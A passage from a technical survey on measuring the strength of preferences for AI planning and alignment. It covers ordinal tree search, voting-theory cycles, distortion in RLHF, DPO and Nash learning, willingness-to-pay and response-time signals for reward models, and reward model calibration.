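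The ordinal version replaces the average with a Borda score, which here is the chance that a random result of one action beats a random result of another, counting ties as half a win. The program jumps if jumping turns out better more often than worse.

Joppen and Fürnkranz compared five programs on seven video games, with four limits on computation for each game. They tried 36 settings for each tree-search method and used the best. The ordinal version of tree search had an average rank of 1.6, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary version. In Whackamole, both versions won every game at the highest computation limit, but the ordinal version scored 72.5 points and the ordinary one 44.4. In Boulderchase, at the same limit, the ordinal version won 62.5% of games and the ordinary one 75%.

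Ordinary tree search averages numerical values, so Joppen and Fürnkranz gave it a simple scale that assigned a third of the range each to lost, unfinished and won games. They acknowledge that other numbers would change its results and could probably improve them. The experiment therefore shows that ordinal search can beat averaging on one hand-made scale, but not that it would still do so with well-chosen numbers.

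The ordinal version also requires more computation. Updating a Borda score took 3 to 20 times as long as updating an average, although the difference for the whole program was much smaller. *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation* (2019) notes that the time and memory needed grow in proportion to the number of distinct results. It limits both by grouping similar results, with finer groups in the parts of the tree that the program searches most.

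A more serious problem is that a Borda score doesn't reflect how bad a loss is. If the only alternative is no treatment, the ordinal rule favours a treatment that helps 51% of patients and kills 49%. Joppen and Fürnkranz simulated a similar choice with 500 patients. One treatment cured 80% of patients and killed the other 20%, while a mild treatment always gave a wellbeing of 0.7. At the setting that produced the highest wellbeing, the ordinal method caused about 84 deaths. Averaging caused about 80, because the scale put death at 0 and a complete cure at 1, so the deadly treatment averaged 0.8. A developer can correct the averaging method by lowering the value of death, which has no effect on the ordinal method. With death at −1, the deadly treatment averages 0.6, below the mild treatment's 0.7.

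Joppen and Fürnkranz's solution is a hierarchy in which the program first discards treatments that cause significantly more deaths, then compares wellbeing only among the rest. At settings with little exploration, this reduced the deaths to between two and five. The hierarchy imposes an extreme trade-off between deaths and wellbeing, although they describe it as avoiding one, because no gain in wellbeing can make up for a significant difference in deaths. With enough data, even a tiny difference in the death rate becomes significant. Such preferences violate the continuity axiom.

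Borda scores also depend on which other actions are available. Suppose a gamble gives the best outcome with probability 60% and the worst with probability 40%, and the alternative is the middle outcome for certain. The gamble scores 0.6 and the sure outcome 0.4. Now add a third action that always gives something slightly worse than the middle outcome. The gamble still scores 0.6, but the sure outcome always beats the new action, so its score rises to (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. The program switches from the gamble to the sure outcome because of an action it has no reason to choose.

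### Why comparing options case by case fails

Comparing options two at a time, without using their scores against other options, can produce a ranking that cycles. *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty* (Dubois, Fargier and Prade, 2013) examines the rule that ranks one option above another if it is more likely to give the better result. Fargier and Perny show that, with three options and three equally likely states of the world, this rule can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

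| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

A does better than B in two of the three states, B does better than C in two, and C does better than A in two. The rule therefore ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. Yet each option gives each outcome with probability 1/3, so an expected-value planner ranks them equally on every scale. The rule's cycle is a version of Condorcet's paradox of voting, with states of the world in place of voters.

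Fargier and Perny prove that no adjustment of the rule removes the problem without giving some states too much influence. Their main condition is that the preference between two options depends only on which gives the better result in each state. They also require that the ranking of outcomes is the same in every state and that there are at least three levels of outcome. Under these conditions, if strict preference is transitive (so that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C), there must be a set of states such that an option that is better in every one of them is preferred, whatever happens in the other states. If each option does better in some state of this set, the rule can't strictly prefer either. Requiring only that strict preferences never form a circle is a weaker condition, but Fargier and Perny report that it still gives some state an absolute veto.

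If the preferences must also be complete and fully transitive, the planner acts as if the most plausible state were certain and considers the next most plausible one only to break a tie. The most plausible state is the counterpart of a dictator in voting theory.

Dubois and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a problem from the statistician Leonard Savage. A cook has broken five eggs into an omelette and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can add it directly, break it into a cup first to check it, or throw it away. Under the ordinal rule, the cook adds the egg directly if it is more likely to be fresh, however serious the doubt, and throws it away if it is more likely to be rotten. If both are equally likely, the rule ranks all three options equally. It never ranks the cup strictly first, although using the cup is the sensible choice when there is serious doubt. Dubois and colleagues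 conclude that such rules are either very risky or indecisive.

The theorems don't rule out every use of a ranking. A quantile planner, or one that maximises its chance of reaching a target, evaluates each option against a fixed standard instead of comparing options state by state, so its preferences don't form cycles. Fargier and Perny propose rules with reference points for this reason. They also suggest an ordinal version of stochastic dominance, which avoids cycles but leaves many pairs of options unranked.

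### One ranking from many people

When many people supply the comparisons, a reply that most of them slightly prefer can win over one that a minority values far more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss with a ratio from the theory of voting:

distortion = best attainable average utility / average utility achieved.

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means a method achieves a third of what it could have. Gölz and colleagues calculate each method's distortion on the population where that method does worst.

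The analysis assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model based on their own utilities. The model multiplies the gap between two utilities by β, the inverse of the temperature T, so people choose more consistently when β is higher. When β is 5, someone picks a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons. The main results concern one prompt at a time, with unlimited comparisons.

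Even with unlimited data, no method can guarantee finding the best reply if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose β is 5, and 20% of people value one special reply at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special reply at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority picks the special reply almost every time and the majority picks it 38% of the time, so overall it wins half its comparisons. Every other pair also splits evenly. The data therefore look the same whichever reply is special, even though the special reply has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others has 0.08.

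Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this, with many replies to choose from, the distortion can reach

b = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β))/(1 − exp(−β)).

The worst-case value is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.53 when β is 5 and 5.00 when β is 10. It gets worse as people become more consistent because almost perfectly consistent choices reveal little about how strongly people prefer one option to another.

Their analysis covers three training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons, then trains the language model to score highly on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model but leads to the same policy in this analysis. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other permitted policy. The table gives the worst-case distortion with and without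 a limit on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution differs from the reference model's.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least b | At least b |
| Nash learning | b | b |
| RLHF and DPO | More than b, at most b² | Can grow exponentially with β |

For β = 5, b² is 6.4. If developers choose the two replies in a pair together instead of independently, the distortion of RLHF with a KL limit can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed β.

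The proof for Nash learning uses the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve, which is steepest at zero, where its slope is β/4, and flattens towards the ends. Straight lines above and below the curve therefore bound any win rate in terms of average utilities. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average utility, so its own average utility must be at least 1/b of that policy's. Otherwise, the upper line would put its win rate below a half.

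RLHF can do much worse because it gives each reply a single score, which depends on the replies it was compared with. In a numerical version of Gölz and colleagues' construction with β = 5, replies A, B and C are worth 0.2, 0 and 1 to 97% of people. To the other 3%, B is worth 1 and A and C are worth 0. If almost all the comparisons involve C, the scores of A and B depend on how often each beats C. B beats C 3.6% of the time and A beats C 3.2% of the time, so B gets the higher reward, even though people would pick A over B in 71% of direct comparisons.

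Now suppose the reference model hardly ever produces C, and the KL limit stops the trained model from producing it much more often. The choice is then, in practice, between A and B. RLHF picks B, which has an average utility of 0.03, even though A has an average utility of 0.19. Nash learning favours A because it uses the direct comparisons between A and B.

These are worst cases, and they don't show how much utility today's language models lose. The exponential result also requires the replies in the comparison data to differ greatly from the reference model's. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two sets of replies match. The risk is probably greater when a developer reuses comparisons collected for a different model.

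The definition of distortion also assumes that we can add up different people's utilities. Gölz and colleagues put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and give everyone the same β, but we can't confirm either assumption from the comparisons. If some people choose less carefully than others, a method that infers the strength of a preference from how consistently someone chooses will give the less careful people's preferences too little weight.

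## How can strength of preference be measured?

Decision analysts, who help people think through difficult choices, measure how much more someone values one outcome than another by offering gambles. Their method, the standard gamble, is a standardized version of Ramsey's question to the traveller. Other methods ask people what an improvement is worth to them or which of two preferences is stronger, or look for signs of strength in how people answer.

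### The standard gamble

A person chooses between the middle of three outcomes for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability q and the worst one otherwise. The analyst varies q until the person finds the two options equally good. If that happens at 40%, the middle outcome is worth 40 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). The ranking of the outcomes alone would fit a value of 60 equally well. People find it hard to name an exact probability, so the analyst usually asks for a series of choices, each halving the remaining range for q. Five choices narrow it to about three percentage points.

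The answer is a break-even probability, which is what an expected-value planner needs. But it gives the right utility only if the person weighs outcomes by their probabilities, and most people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. In 1992, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed a formula for the weight people give to a probability p of a gain:

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61).

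A person who follows this formula finds the gamble and the sure outcome equally good when w(q), rather than q, equals the outcome's utility as a fraction of the scale. They would answer 46% for an outcome worth 40, which is fairly close, but 95% for one worth 80 and 3% for one worth 10. A planner that treated these answers as utilities would choose a sure outcome worth 80 over a 90% chance of the best outcome.

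People also give extra weight to certainty, as in Allais's choices between lottery tickets. To reduce this effect, the analyst can replace the sure outcome with a 50% chance of it and a 50% chance of the worst outcome. For someone who maximises expected utility, this halves the answer, from 46% to 23%. The formula predicts an answer of about 8%, so two questions that should give the same scale would put the middle outcome at 46 and at 16.

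A third bias arises if people think of the sure outcome as something they already have, because they then see the worst outcome as a loss. Suppose someone weighs losses twice as heavily as gains but has no other bias. For an outcome worth 40, the possible gain is 60 and the possible loss is 40, so they are indifferent between the two options when 60q = 2 × 40 × (1 − q), which gives q ≈ 57%.

An analyst who knows a person's weighting curve can correct for its effect by using w(q) as the utility. But the curve differs between people, so the analyst has to ask each person more questions to estimate it.

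### Why one model's wins may not be enough

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, ask people to name a sum of money instead. They start with a developer choosing between whole language models, each of which answers many prompts. They assume the developer's preferences between models satisfy the four axioms of expected utility. Those preferences then correspond to a reward for each reply to each prompt, and the best model has the highest total expected reward over all prompts.

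No training method that uses only comparisons of replies to the same prompt can always select the best available model. The proof needs only two models, A and B, and two prompts. A gives the better reply to the first prompt and B to the second. Two developers could agree on which reply is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. The one who cares more about the first prompt prefers A, and the other prefers B. Their comparisons are identical, so any method that uses only these comparisons must choose the same model for both developers, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

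If a third model could give A's reply to the first prompt and B's to the second, both developers would choose it and the problem would disappear. The theorem therefore matters only if improving some replies makes others worse. To test this, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with DPO, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these increases may have come from imperfect training rather than unavoidable trade-offs.

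The theorem also assumes comparisons without noise. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that noise would reveal strength of preference, because people reject an obvious spelling error about as consistently as dangerous medical advice.

A second theorem shows that comparisons within a prompt don't determine the relative scale of rewards across prompts. This scale matters because multiplying each prompt's rewards by a different amount can change which model is best, although adding a different constant to each can't. Without knowing the scale, the method can't determine whether a win on one prompt is worth more than a win on another.

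### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers for the most they would be happy to spend to get the better reply instead of the worse one. If w is the sum, training adjusts the rewards of the worse reply y and the better reply y′ to make

(r(y′) − r(y) − w)²

as small as possible. If someone would pay $4 to move from the worst outcome to the middle one and $6 to move from there to the best, the gaps are 4 and 6, and the break-even probability is 40%. With enough sincere answers, this method always finds the best available model, provided that a dollar is worth the same to the person whatever else they have.

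Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave more than 25,000 such judgments on replies from Chatbot Arena and from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. They estimated that naming a sum made each comparison take roughly 6–10% longer, but they do not appear to have been timed. One pair with a high value (6.34) contained a full answer about data structures and a reply that was only a spreadsheet error message. A pair with a low value (0.13) contained two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family".

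Whitfill and Slocum tested whether the sums contained information that comparisons lack. They trained one model on the sums and another on the comparisons alone, then used each to predict sums held out from training. The model trained on the sums had a 56% lower mean squared error. The test favours that model, because its training minimised the same kind of error, while the other model had no information about the typical size of the sums. The 56% difference therefore doesn't measure how much better the first model was at telling strong preferences from weak ones.

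They also argue that the sums contradict the Bradley-Terry model because the sums don't follow a logistic distribution. This is weaker evidence, since the model describes how answers about one pair vary and doesn't constrain how the gaps are distributed across pairs.

### Does training on the sums help?

The most informative of their three training experiments used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could judge the models as a whole. The labellers compared the replies to each prompt, named a sum for each, and then said which model they preferred. With so few prompts, DPO in effect picks the model that wins on more of them. The alternative, cardinal DPO, picks the one with the larger total of stated sums. Over 401 trials, cardinal DPO chose a model the labeller liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. In the 48 trials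 where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%. (They add up to more than 100% because labellers sometimes liked both models equally.)

This is good evidence that people's sums add up roughly as the theory requires. However, Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the advantage may be somewhat overstated.

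In the second experiment, a reward model provided the preference labels instead of people. Cardinal DPO learned from the exact differences between the reward model's scores, while DPO learned only which response scored higher. Cardinal DPO's average reward was 50% higher, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. But the labels contained no errors and used the same scale as the final test, so this is close to the best case for Cardinal DPO.

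The third experiment trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on the labellers' real judgments.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the labeller | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Agrees, weighted by the stated sum | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Agrees, when the replies differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Agrees, when they differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, a test against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

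We would expect this pattern if the sums direct training towards the more important differences. But neither method agreed with the labellers much more often than chance, and the results have no error bars. They also depend heavily on the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With a tenth of the usual penalty, weighted agreement was 75.6% for cardinal DPO and 47.2% for DPO. With two and a half times the usual penalty, it was 28.2% and 22.8%.

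### Is a dollar the same for everyone?

A rich person may offer more than a poor one for the same improvement. Suppose one labeller would pay $4 to move from the worst outcome to the middle one and $6 to move from there to the best. A second labeller with the same tastes who cares half as much about each dollar would pay $12 for the upper step. A developer who combined the first labeller's price for the lower step with the second's price for the upper step would get a break-even probability of 4/16, or 25%, instead of the 40% that either labeller's own prices give.

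Whitfill and Slocum correct for this by dividing each labeller's sums by their standard deviation, which gives everyone the same spread. The correction works in this example, but it assumes that every labeller sees equally important pairs and cares about them equally. In the training data, no two labellers judged the same pair. If one of them got most of the medical questions, the division would shrink gaps that really were larger. On a small set of shared pairs, the labellers agreed only about 67% of the time.

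The labellers also never paid the sums they named. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis to argue that stated and paid sums are not very different. Exaggerating every sum by the same factor does no harm, but uneven errors are more serious. For example, a labeller who hesitates to name more than $10 for any reply compresses the largest gaps, so a planner underestimates how bad a disaster is. The labellers also earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which may have encouraged them to guess a typical sum instead of reporting their own.

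The theory treats a person's utility as the reward from the reply plus the money they have left. Someone with this utility would be indifferent between $50 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. Many people would take the $50, although the assumption may be reasonable for very small sums. Whitfill and Slocum mention, as future work, inferring ratings from choices between lotteries, which would avoid the need to measure preferences through money.

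### Signals people give without being asked

When people have a strong preference, they often decide faster and agree with one another more. Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank, a method that learns from such signals. It assumes only that a faster answer means a stronger preference within a suitable group of comparisons, not that any number of seconds corresponds to a particular strength.

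1. Divide the comparisons into groups in which the signal means the same thing, for example by putting each labeller's answers in a separate group.
2. Write each comparison with the winner first.
3. Sort each group from the fastest answer to the slowest, and add an imaginary comparison with a reward gap of 0 at the end.
4. Have the reward model predict the gap between winner and loser for every comparison.
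5. Adjust the model so that its gaps make the observed order more probable.

The last step uses the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings. It fills the places from the top, and a comparison's chance of taking the next place is exp(gap) divided by the sum of exp(gap) over everything not yet placed. Suppose a group has two comparisons, with predicted gaps of 2 for the faster answer and 1 for the slower. The probability of the observed order is

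e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.49.

If the model predicts the gaps the other way round, the probability is only 0.22, so training pushes the first gap above the second. The imaginary comparison at the bottom keeps both gaps positive, so winners score higher than losers. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, so a developer can mix in data with no strength signal.

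Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with simulated response times, where the true utilities were known. Each run had 50 training comparisons in five groups, each with its own random response speed. ResponseRank needed 61–83% as much data as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to perform equally well. When choices and times contained no random errors, the correlation between true and learned utility gaps was 0.67 for ResponseRank and 0.53 for Bradley-Terry. Ranking all the comparisons together instead of in groups lowered ResponseRank's correlation to 0.42, and shuffling the response times lowered it to 0.27, so using misleading response times can give worse results than leaving them out.

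Real response times were a poor signal of preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of replies, tested the models on the benchmark RewardBench 2, and averaged the scores over 30 runs.

| Strength signal | Score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Agreement between the four people | 55.6% |
| Labeller's own rating, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2% |
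| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |

Response time did no better than a random order. In this dataset it correlated with the length of the replies (0.47) but hardly at all with how much people agreed. The recorded time also included answering further questions and writing justifications, so a simpler task might give a better signal. The gain from the labellers' own ratings was not statistically significant.

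Agreement did help, and with this signal ResponseRank matched the final Bradley-Terry score using about 30% fewer pairs. This didn't save labour, because measuring agreement took four judgments per pair. The extra judgments alone don't explain the gain, because when Kaufmann and colleagues gave the Bradley-Terry model the agreement scores as target probabilities, its score rose by only 0.5 points, which wasn't significant. RewardBench 2 measures whether a reward model picks the right replies, so these results show that information about strength can improve a ranking, but not that the gaps between reward scores are accurate enough to plan with.

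Another experiment trained agents with the learned rewards on three simulated robots and a highway-merging task, using the true differences in return as the signal of preference strength. ResponseRank had the higher final reward on three of the four tasks, but most differences were within the margin of error. The largest apparent gain was on a swimming robot, where it scored 168 against 21, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±200 on the 168.

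### Comparing one preference with another

A developer can also ask people directly which of two preferences is stronger. In the running example, the question is whether moving from the middle outcome to the best is a bigger improvement than moving from the worst to the middle. A yes is enough to decide the choice when the gamble is even, but not when it has a 45% chance of the best outcome. For that, the developer needs more outcomes in between. An outcome exactly halfway up the scale splits it into two equal steps, and other outcomes can split those steps again to make a finer scale. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result that a ranking of differences can, under reasonable assumptions, determine utilities up to a linear transformation. MACBETH, a method from decision analysis, builds scales from similar judgments.

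Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, use such answers to train language models. A margin is an amount by which the winner's reward has to exceed the loser's before the training loss becomes small. Their method sets it separately for each comparison. If people prefer A to B more strongly than C to D, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−(gap between A and B − gap between C and D))).

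The second gap is the margin. Training treats it as fixed because the model could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing its preference between C and D. To keep training stable, Chittepu and colleagues also limit the margin to between 0 and 10 and compute it from a slowly changing copy of the model.

They compared two ways of choosing which preferences to pair. One pairs them at random, so strong preferences appear more often as the stronger member, which is the one the model learns from. The other gives every preference an equal number of turns as the stronger member. In tests on a model with 3 billion parameters, equal turns gave 80% accuracy on new comparisons, while random pairing and ordinary DPO each gave 71%. Both ways of pairing had rank correlations of about 0.37 with the true gaps. But the ordinary correlation, which also depends on the sizes of the gaps, was 0.36 for random pairing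 and only 0.24 for equal turns, below DPO's 0.29. Equal turns therefore ranked replies more accurately but distorted the scale more, which could mislead an expected-value planner.

A separate reward model preferred replies from random pairing to ordinary DPO's in 62% of cases, compared with 58% for replies from equal turns. The labels in this comparison came from language models' scores. When Chittepu and colleagues instead asked another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to compare the preferences, random pairing again won in 62% of cases. They argue that people should find it easier to compare preferences than to give a number, but none of the experiments asked people.

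Graded ratings are the older source of margins. A labeller marks a reply as slightly or much better, and the developer assigns a number to each grade. Meta used these margins in developing its language model Llama 2 and found that they improved the accuracy of the helpfulness reward model, particularly when the two replies were easy to tell apart. The distances depend partly on the developer's numbers, and the step from "slightly" to "much" may not be the same size for every labeller. Chittepu and colleagues note that people who agree on which reply is better may still give inconsistent scores.

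Another approach multiplies the training loss by the strength rating. This is like repeating the stronger preferences in the training data, so the model fits them more closely. But if every label for a pair has the same rating, weighting doesn't change the reward gap that best fits those labels, so it doesn't make a larger gap mean a stronger preference.

### Which methods give an interval scale?

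On an interval scale, only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Each method can produce one, but under different assumptions.

| Method | Gives an interval scale if |
|---|---|
| Standard gamble | The person maximises expected utility, or the analyst corrects for their biases |
| Willingness to pay | A dollar has the same value throughout, and the stated sums are sincere |
| Graded ratings | The developer's numbers match the real sizes of the steps, for every labeller and prompt |
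| Comparing preferences | People judge differences consistently, and there are enough outcomes to build a ruler |
| Response time or agreement | The signal always rises or falls with strength within a group, and enough comparisons link the groups |

For planning under uncertainty, every method except the standard gamble also relies on people accepting gambles in line with the strength of their preferences. Abdellaoui and colleagues found some support for this assumption in an experiment that measured people's utility for money both from gambles and from direct judgments of strength. The gamble-based measurements were inconsistent when analysed with expected utility. Once the analysis allowed for probability weighting, they were consistent and agreed well with the direct judgments. It is not yet known whether the same holds for replies from a language model, or for outcomes as bad as a medical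 disaster.

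## How well calibrated are reward models?

A reward model trained on comparisons predicts how often people will choose one reply over another. It is calibrated if those predictions match people's actual choices, which we can check. For example, among pairs for which the model gives the first reply a 70% chance of winning, the first reply should win 70% of the time. Most developers have no direct measurements of strength of preference, so this check is often their only evidence about the gaps between scores.

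Researchers usually plot calibration in a reliability diagram. They group comparisons into bins by predicted probability and plot the observed win rate in each bin against the average prediction. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. For predictions above 50%, points below the diagonal mean the model is overconfident.

The expected calibration error summarizes the diagram in one number. For each bin, we take the distance between the observed rate and the average prediction, then average these distances, weighting each bin by its share of the comparisons.

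| Average prediction | Share of comparisons | Observed win rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 40% | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 20% | 80% | 15 points |

Here the expected calibration error is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 percentage points, or 0.07.

Datasets often list the winner first, which would make the first response's observed win rate 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, therefore counts each comparison twice, once in each order.

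A reward model can have a low calibration error and still fail to distinguish good replies from bad ones. If it gives every reply the same score, it predicts 50% for every pair, which is perfectly calibrated when each pair is counted in both orders. Errors can also cancel within a bin. If people choose the first reply 90% of the time in half of the pairs and 50% in the other half, predicting 70% for every pair gives a calibration error of zero.

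### Order, rates and distances

A reward model can get three things right: the ranking of the replies, the rates at which people choose them, and the differences in value between them. Correct differences imply a correct ranking, but otherwise none of these guarantees another.

Suppose a reward model gets the order, relative distances and scale of its rewards right, and we multiply those rewards by three. The order and relative distances stay the same, but a gap of 1 becomes a gap of 3. The model now predicts that people will choose the better reply 95% of the time, when they actually choose it 73% of the time. Cubing positive rewards instead would preserve only their order.

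A reward model can also predict perfectly how often labellers prefer one response to another, yet get wrong how much better the preferred response is. This can happen if labellers reject spelling errors as consistently as dangerous medical advice, even though the advice is much worse.

A reward model can predict preference rates correctly and still rank options in the wrong order of value. Suppose labellers know whether a patient has an allergy, but the reward model isn't given this information. For the 60% of patients without the allergy, treatment A is slightly better than B. For the other 40%, A is dangerous. Labellers choose A in 60% of comparisons, and the model correctly predicts 60%, so A gets the higher reward although B is better on average. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a general proof by Siththaranjan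 and colleagues that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards rank options by their average chance of winning (the Borda score) rather than by expected utility. The proof applies when preferences depend on context missing from the model's input and all pairs are equally common.

The way developers build their dataset can also distort the distances between rewards. Pukdee and colleagues showed that if the rejected replies in best-of-N data are separate random samples, the fitted reward depends only on a reply's rank among the sampled replies. For example, a developer might sample more middling replies, so that one reply falls from the 50th percentile to the 20th while another stays at the 90th. The gap between their fitted rewards would then grow by a factor of about 2.6, even though neither reply has changed in value.

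### Are Bradley-Terry scores merely ordinal?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), written for practitioners, describes Bradley-Terry scores as ordinal rather than calibrated. This seems to conflict with how developers train the models, because they use log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities.

In the same guide's worked example of that loss, an event happens 70% of the time. A forecaster who says 70% has an average loss of 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611. Saying 50% raises it to 0.693, and saying 90% raises it to 0.764 because the loss is large in the 30% of cases where the event doesn't happen. The loss is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability minimises its average. The Brier score, the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 or 0), is also strictly proper.

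The two views are compatible. The gap between two scores corresponds to the probability that one response is preferred to the other, although a single score isn't a probability. Training makes this preference probability accurate if there are enough data, the model can represent the true preference rates, and the test pairs come from the same distribution as the training pairs.

A reward model trained on too little data may order every training pair correctly, and further training then keeps widening the gap between the two rewards in each pair. People still disagree about new pairs, so the model's predictions for them are overconfident.

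The second condition fails if no single score per reply can reproduce the rates. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested this restriction on data about films and political parties. They trained a separate classifier for each pair of items and got well-calibrated predictions, but calibration became poor when they converted those predictions into one score per item. Even when the model fits, it learns the rates in the labels, including any labelling errors.

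The third condition fails whenever a developer uses the reward model on prompts or replies unlike its training data. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) found that both accuracy and calibration changed in these cases, and that unfamiliar replies had more effect than unfamiliar prompts.

So "merely ordinal" is a sensible default for a reward model that nobody has checked, but it isn't a property of the Bradley-Terry method.

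### What have researchers measured?

Thies and colleagues measured calibration on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model scores four replies to each prompt, only one of which is correct. They tested the leaderboard's Bradley-Terry models, converted each set of four scores into probabilities that each reply is best, and sorted the probabilities into ten bins of equal width. They excluded a category in which several answers can be correct, and two models whose scores have a different meaning.

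Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but not always. The link was strongest for safety prompts and for "focus", which tests whether a model detects off-topic replies. It was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that safety and focus allow degrees of correctness, which a model's confidence can reflect. In mathematics, one small slip makes an answer wrong even if it looks nearly perfect.

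There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these results to preference rates. First, the benchmark measures how often a reply is correct, not how often people choose it. If people sometimes pick a wrong proof, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will be underconfident about which proof is correct. Second, the results depend on the method for converting scores to probabilities. The formula in the paper's appendix divides each reply's reward by the sum of the four rewards, which is right only if "reward" there means the exponential of the usual Bradley-Terry score. For scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, using the exponentials gives the first reply a 61% chance of being best, while using the raw scores gives it 67%.

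A model can be well calibrated on pairs but poorly calibrated on larger sets. In one of Thies and colleagues' examples, all six rankings of three items are equally common. A model assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of two opposite rankings and 1/12 to each of the other four. It correctly gives each item a 1/2 chance of beating any other. But it gives the item in the middle of the two favoured rankings only a 1/6 chance of being best, when the true chance is 1/3. A developer who keeps the best of many replies should therefore check calibration on sets of that size.

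*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports accuracy and calibration error for three models on the original RewardBench. A baseline with 32 billion parameters had an accuracy of 69.6% and a calibration error of 26.7%. A reward model that predicts a probability for each quality rating had an accuracy of 81.0% and a calibration error of 10.6%, and a version with further training had 90.9% and 5.2%. Accuracy and calibration improved together here too. These calibration errors are for judging whether a reply is bad, normal or good, so we can't compare them directly with errors on pairs.

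#### Automated judges

Many developers now use a language model as the judge instead of a separate reward model. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such judges to predict the share of a population that would prefer the second of two replies. In their most successful method, each training comparison had a single label, and the judge's reward was 1 minus the Brier score. Li and colleagues prove that the judge maximises its average reward by predicting the true preference rate, if it can represent that rate. Their method doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model.

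They used 50,000 comparisons with one label each and tested the judges on 1,000 others with ten labels each. The table compares the method with the judge's untrained probabilities and with temperature scaling, which divides all the judge's gaps by the same number.

| Judge and method | Calibration error | Mean squared error | Agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, untrained | 0.129 | 0.116 | 80.7% |
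| Gemma-2-9B, temperature scaling | 0.083 | 0.084 | 80.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained | 0.088 | 0.076 | 87.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, untrained | 0.210 | 0.178 | 73.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, temperature scaling | 0.153 | 0.117 | 74.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained | 0.102 | 0.089 | 85.8% |

On Gemma, temperature scaling had the lowest calibration error, but the trained judge came closer to the right rate for individual pairs. The judge's mean squared error was still 0.076, which corresponds to a typical miss of 28 percentage points on a single pair. Random variation among ten labels explains at most 0.025 of that, and subtracting it leaves a typical miss of about 23 points. A judge with a calibration error of 9 points can evidently be much further off on most of the comparisons a planner might care about.

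The labels came from another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which played a range of personas. The experiment shows that a judge can learn a distribution of preferences, but it doesn't show that the judge has learned the distribution among people.

#### Actively learned rewards

A prediction of 50% can mean that people disagree, or that the model was trained on too few replies of that kind. To tell these apart, developers often train several reward models and measure how much their scores vary. Suppose reply A's reward is 2 and reply B's is 1, each plus or minus 0.5. The predicted chance that A wins is 73%, but it could be as low as 50% or as high as 88%. *RewardUQ* compared several ways of producing such ranges and found that the size of the model and the choice of model to start training from mattered most. Most earlier work started from a general language model, and *RewardUQ* suggests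 that one already tuned as a reward model would often have been better.

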